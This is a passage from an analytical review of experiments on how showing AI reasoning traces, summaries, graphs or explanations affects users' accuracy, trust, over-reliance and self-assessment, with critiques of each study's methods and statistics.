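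Wang and colleagues found the reverse. On verbal problems, the graph group rated satisfaction 0.76 points lower on a 7-point scale than the text group, and usability 0.72 points lower. On visual puzzles, the graph group rated satisfaction 0.74 points higher and engagement 0.99 points higher. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Delarue and colleagues on recommender systems, in which people found graphs more usable and intuitive but sometimes understood more from text.

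Satisfaction on the verbal problems may have been low partly because the graph made errors in the AI's reasoning easier to see and people blamed the graph for them. About 23% of the people who used graphs for these problems linked their confidence in the design to the AI's accuracy, compared with 6% for the visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after finding a mistake in its logic.

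The gap is less clear in Lim and colleagues' study. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format overall, but by only two votes over plain chain of thought. More participants chose plain chain of thought than any other format as the easiest for detecting errors, so many of them recognised its main strength. The split was wider when participants were asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, with 16 choosing Plan-and-Solve and only 4 choosing plain chain of thought.

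Ratings like these made up much of the evidence for ReTrace and almost all of it for Hippo. A developer who chose formats by satisfaction in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have used text for the verbal problems, where people given text followed more wrong answers, and graphs for the visual puzzles, where people given graphs rejected more right ones.

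## How visible reasoning affects performance, trust and self-assessment

The experiments on diagrams and text mostly compared different ways of showing reasoning. Chatbot users have a more basic choice between looking at the reasoning and just reading the answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people online. Visible reasoning made people like and trust the AI more, but it didn't help them solve problems or judge how well they had done.

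### An answer, a summary or the full trace

Each participant worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and assigned people to three groups:

- 187 people saw only the final answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.
- 189 people saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning together with its answer.
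- 183 people saw the full trace of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and then had to press a button to see its final answer.

The full traces had to come from another model because GPT-5 provides only summaries. To keep the advice equally good, Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems on which each model scored five out of ten. Participants had to consult the model at least once per problem and could ask it anything else. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then estimated at the end how many of the ten they had got right.

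| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal, −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Both kinds of visible reasoning raised the chat's appeal (how interesting, exciting and novel people found it) by about 0.45 standard deviations and trust by 0.26 to 0.30. Workload didn't differ significantly.

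The fairest comparison is between summaries and bare answers, because GPT-5 produced both. The difference in scores was tiny (d = −0.05, p = 0.639, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). A 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.4 problems worse with summaries to 0.2 problems better, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

The full-trace group did worse than the answer-only group (d = −0.54, p < 0.001), but the cause is harder to identify. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b and the answer-only group used GPT-5, and two models that score the same can still differ in how persuasive their wrong answers are. Follow-up questions might also have drawn more right answers out of GPT-5. In addition, only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the differences in model and presentation. The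 result is good evidence against showing this model's traces in this way, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5's users would do worse if they could read its full traces.

All three groups beat the models' score of five, so participants must have rejected some of the wrong answers. The paper's discussion says that performance with full traces "sat at the model-alone benchmark", but in its results that group scored significantly above the benchmark (d = 0.38). The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three versions was better than no help.

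In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. The paper suggests that long traces may encourage people to delegate, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). About one in ten people in the full-trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

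### Estimates that ignored the scores

People thought they had solved about eight problems whatever they saw. The full-trace group overestimated its score by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group did. Nearly all of that gap comes from the full-trace group's lower scores, because the two groups' estimates differ by only 0.01. People who saw full traces therefore did worse than those who saw only answers, but thought they had done about as well.

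Within each group, estimates had almost no relation to scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. Confidence in individual answers was a little more informative. It was 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with no significant difference between groups. A Brier score combines this ability to tell right from wrong with the overall level of confidence:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

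Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The groups averaged 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by setting the slider to 50 every time.

Part of this overconfidence comes from the choice of problems, because the researchers selected questions so that the AI would be wrong half the time and didn't tell participants. Someone who expects a current model to do well on a law school test could reasonably guess eight out of ten. The size of the overestimate is therefore a poor guide to overconfidence in everyday use, though the comparison between groups is still fair.

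Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who rated themselves higher overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18). Perhaps they rate themselves generously on everything, but either way, self-reports are a poor measure of whether users think critically about AI.

### What the mediation analysis can establish

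To explain the overestimates, Fernandes and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. They tested trust and appeal together. In simplified form, the model for appeal is

appeal = a × (saw reasoning)

overestimate = c′ × (saw reasoning) + b₁ × trust + b₂ × appeal

and the indirect effect through appeal is a × b₂. With every variable measured in standard deviations, the full-trace group gives 0.45 × 0.15, or about 0.067 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.129). The figure for summaries is almost identical. The route through trust was not significant once appeal was in the model.

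These effects are small. The standard deviation of the overestimates was about two problems, so an effect of 0.067 standard deviations is roughly 0.14 problems, a fifth of the 0.70-problem gap between full traces and bare answers. For summaries, the paper reports full mediation, meaning that the effect passed entirely through the intermediate variables. But summaries had not significantly increased overestimation (0.22 problems, p = 0.546), so there was hardly any effect to mediate.

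The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can conclude that visible reasoning raised appeal, at least where the model was the same. But appeal itself wasn't randomly assigned, so they can't conclude that it raised the estimates. People who believed they had done well may have found the chat more appealing as a result. Trust and appeal were also strongly correlated (r = 0.65), and trust had a significant indirect effect too when the researchers tested it on its own, so the finding that appeal matters and trust doesn't is fragile.

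An experiment that changed a trace's appeal but kept its content and length the same would be much more convincing. Fernandes and colleagues propose a similar experiment that varies the text's fluency at a fixed length.

### Two ways to feel that one understands

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. According to the fluency account, people treat this ease as a sign that they know something. A tidy explanation of Betty's wallet problem is easy to read, and a reader may mistake that ease for an understanding of the sum. Fernandes and colleagues consider their mediation result consistent with this account.

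The result is consistent with a fluency explanation, but the support is indirect because the study didn't measure how easy the traces were to read. Its measure of appeal covered interest, excitement and novelty. The other half of the same questionnaire covered clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which seems closer to fluency. Full traces scored higher on that half than bare answers (1.07 against 0.89), but summaries, which ought to be the easiest to read, scored 0.94 and didn't differ reliably from either. The mediation analysis left that half out.

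The illusion of explanatory depth is a different kind of error, in which people believe they know how something works in detail until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, write out step by step how one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were typically lower. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues reported a similar drop among people without technical training who had used feature scores to work out how an AI model behaved.

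The same procedure would be easy to apply to a reasoning trace. A reader of the wallet trace would rate how well they understand R1's answer, write down how R1 got from the parents' $15 to a total of $95 and what made it recheck the sum, then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would suggest that the first was too high. The ratings wouldn't show whether the reader's explanation was correct, and Levy and colleagues found that readers are bad at identifying which sentences influenced which.

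The two accounts predict different results. If fluency is the cause, rougher wording should lower people's confidence even if they never have to explain anything. If the cause is that people haven't tested their understanding, having to explain should lower their confidence even if the wording stays the same. Fernandes and colleagues varied neither the wording nor whether people had to explain, so their results fit both accounts.

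### Traces that train models well and read badly

Developers also use traces as training material, and a trace that is good for that purpose needn't be pleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four types of trace for questions about which events in someone's life overlapped in time:

- traces written by DeepSeek-R1
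- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- short correct traces that a program produced by picking out the relevant facts

They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each type. Separately, they recruited 25 people per type, who each read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
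|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Accuracy after training | Best for three of four models | In between | In between | Lower than summaries and explanations |

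R1's traces were generally the best for training but got the worst ratings. The program's traces were rated the clearest but gave worse training results than either the summaries or the explanations. This is fair evidence that a trace can be useful to a model without being readable, which undermines the assumption that one text can serve both purposes. It doesn't show that traces are useful because they are hard to read, since R1's traces were also much wordier and so gave the models more text to learn from.

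The decimals in these ratings mean little. The paper calls the ratings medians, but participants rated mental demand once, in whole numbers, and the median of 25 whole numbers can't be 4.65. Their average can't be 4.65 either, because it would have to be a multiple of 0.04. The paper also gives the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another. The ranking probably still holds, because the gap between R1's traces and the rest is large.

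More importantly, none of these questions tests comprehension. Participants said whether they could anticipate the next step, but they didn't have to predict a hidden step or find a planted error. The questions about "faithfulness" concerned gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the facts supplied, so they don't measure whether a trace reflects the model's computation. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use such traces only to improve models, and should write separate explanations for users. The ratings support offering people something shorter, but the study of Graphionale showed that people can prefer one format and make better decisions with another.

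Frustration with R1's traces also seems to conflict with Fernandes and colleagues' finding that full traces were appealing and no more work than bare answers. Differences between the tasks may explain this. It is tedious to read pages of deliberation about which of several dates overlap when the answer is plainly in the facts, whereas people have a reason to want help with a hard logic problem. Fernandes and colleagues' participants could also skim the trace, while Bhambri and colleagues' participants had to judge it.

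### When checking is cheaper than solving

The case for showing reasoning is stronger when readers can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's recommendation. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but if an AI proposes 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer.

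Most explanations in earlier experiments don't work like that. Highlighting "slow" in a film review shows what a classifier reacted to, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is negative. Fok and Weld list 29 results from studies of AI advice and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance:

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Results | Better than either alone | Not better | Unclear |
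|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence also outperformed both, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The list is better evidence that most explanations don't help than that checking is the whole reason some do. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. The five successes also involve different tasks from the failures, and a maze or a trivia question may suit teamwork for reasons unrelated to checking.

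Fok and Weld's argument also makes faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether someone should accept a particular answer. The multiplication proves that 89 and 97 are right even if the model's explanation of how it found them is made up. That seems correct for checking answers. Predicting how the model will behave on the next problem still requires a faithful account, and they exclude that use from their claim.

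### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. On this account, if checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without using the explanation. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check that always catches and corrects the error is worth 10 cents on average, so people should check if the effort bothers them less than losing 10 cents would. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent.

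Across five experiments, 731 people helped a simulated AI choose which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, close to what people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, or a written list of moves such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

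| Comparison | Estimated reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or answer only, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or answer only, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or answer only, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path or written moves, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path or written moves, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
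| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentages. A positive number means that people followed fewer wrong answers in the first condition named. Highlighting clearly helped in the hard maze, a 50 × 50 grid, where tracing a line is far quicker than searching for the exit. It had no visible effect in the easy maze, which people could solve at a glance. The researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium maze but didn't find one, though the interval doesn't rule one out.

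Of the explanations tested here, the written moves most resemble a reasoning trace. They contained the same information as the highlighted path, yet people who got them followed wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance because people could check it by eye, whereas matching a list of moves to a maze is slow.

This is strong evidence for the account, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took in several ways and mostly got the results they had predicted. In the hard maze, the benefit of highlighting also reappeared in the experiment with bonuses. The account is difficult to extend from mazes to language. The simulated AI's mistakes were always visible as a line through a wall, which anyone can recognise. A bad inference in a law school problem looks much like a good one, and the reader may need to solve the problem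 to tell them apart.

Under this account, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to follow more wrong answers as explanations became harder to use, and they found this with the written moves. Fernandes and colleagues take the account to predict the opposite, that long, effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, and so present their results as evidence against it. But under the account, a long trace that takes as much effort to check as the problem takes to solve shouldn't help, and it didn't help their participants. The drop below the answer-only group needs another explanation, since the hard-to-use explanations in the mazes didn't help but did no harm.

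Fernandes and colleagues suggest a good test of whether traces improve judgement only when people can quickly verify the answer. Researchers could keep the task the same and give some people a way to check, such as a calculator or a search.

Sources and contradictions may also make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined both, first in a think-aloud study of people using a language model and then in a controlled experiment. It identifies accurate, relevant sources and highlighted inconsistencies as promising ways to help people decide when to rely on an answer. Both fit the account based on the effort of checking. If a trace lists the grandparents' gift as $30 in one line and $45 in another, a reader can see that something is wrong without solving the problem. But a reader can't spot a consistent mistake this way, and a source helps only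 if the user opens it and it supports the claim.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think even when they wouldn't choose to. Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making users wait for the AI's explanation or commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations.

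However, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment, people also relied less on the AI when it was right, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high need for cognition benefited most, so forcing functions may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept whatever the AI says.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment predates reasoning models. The closest test with traces comes from Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group, where a button hid the final answer so that people would form their own view first. That group had the lowest scores. This doesn't show that thinking first backfires, because no group saw full traces without the button, and participants didn't have to enter an answer before pressing it. Few of them mentioned the button. Hiding only the final answer was also a weak measure, since a full trace usually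 reaches an answer before the model formally states it. To make people think independently, an interface would have to hide the trace too.

Without being told to, 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of those with summaries said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's. The paper describes this as the most promising way to use a trace. It doesn't report whether these people scored higher, and if they did, it might only be because people who are good at logic problems prefer to try them first.

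Rewards and penalties can also get people to put in more effort. The 50-cent bonus reduced over-reliance in the mazes, and Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, found a similar effect with difficult questions that people were free to leave unanswered. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice hardly ever declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people sought and followed the advice less, answered more accurately and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

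This experiment tested advice without visible reasoning, which helps in interpreting Fernandes and colleagues' results. People became much too confident when given only an answer, so traces can't be the only cause of overconfidence, and removing them wouldn't eliminate it. Incentives are also hard to apply outside an experiment, because someone has to know the right answer to pay people for giving it.

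In the most dramatic result from the maze studies, over-reliance fell to 0% when the software turned the AI's path blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and it has the same limitation, because the software needed the location of the mistake. If a program could find the faulty step in a reasoning trace that reliably, it could just reject the answer.

Several other remedies are recommendations that Fernandes and colleagues make on the strength of their results but didn't test:

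- Ask users "What do you think?" while the model is still generating, so that they have a view of their own to compare with the trace.
- Remove rhetorical flourishes and human-sounding remarks from traces, to make them less persuasive.
- Stop describing traces as windows into the model's inner workings.

The first has the most support because it resembles the forcing functions that worked for Buçinca and colleagues, although a question users can ignore is much milder than a step they must complete. The second depends on the fluency account, which the study supports only indirectly, and it could backfire if rougher text makes checking harder. The third would make product descriptions more accurate, but nobody in these studies measured whether a different description changes what people do.
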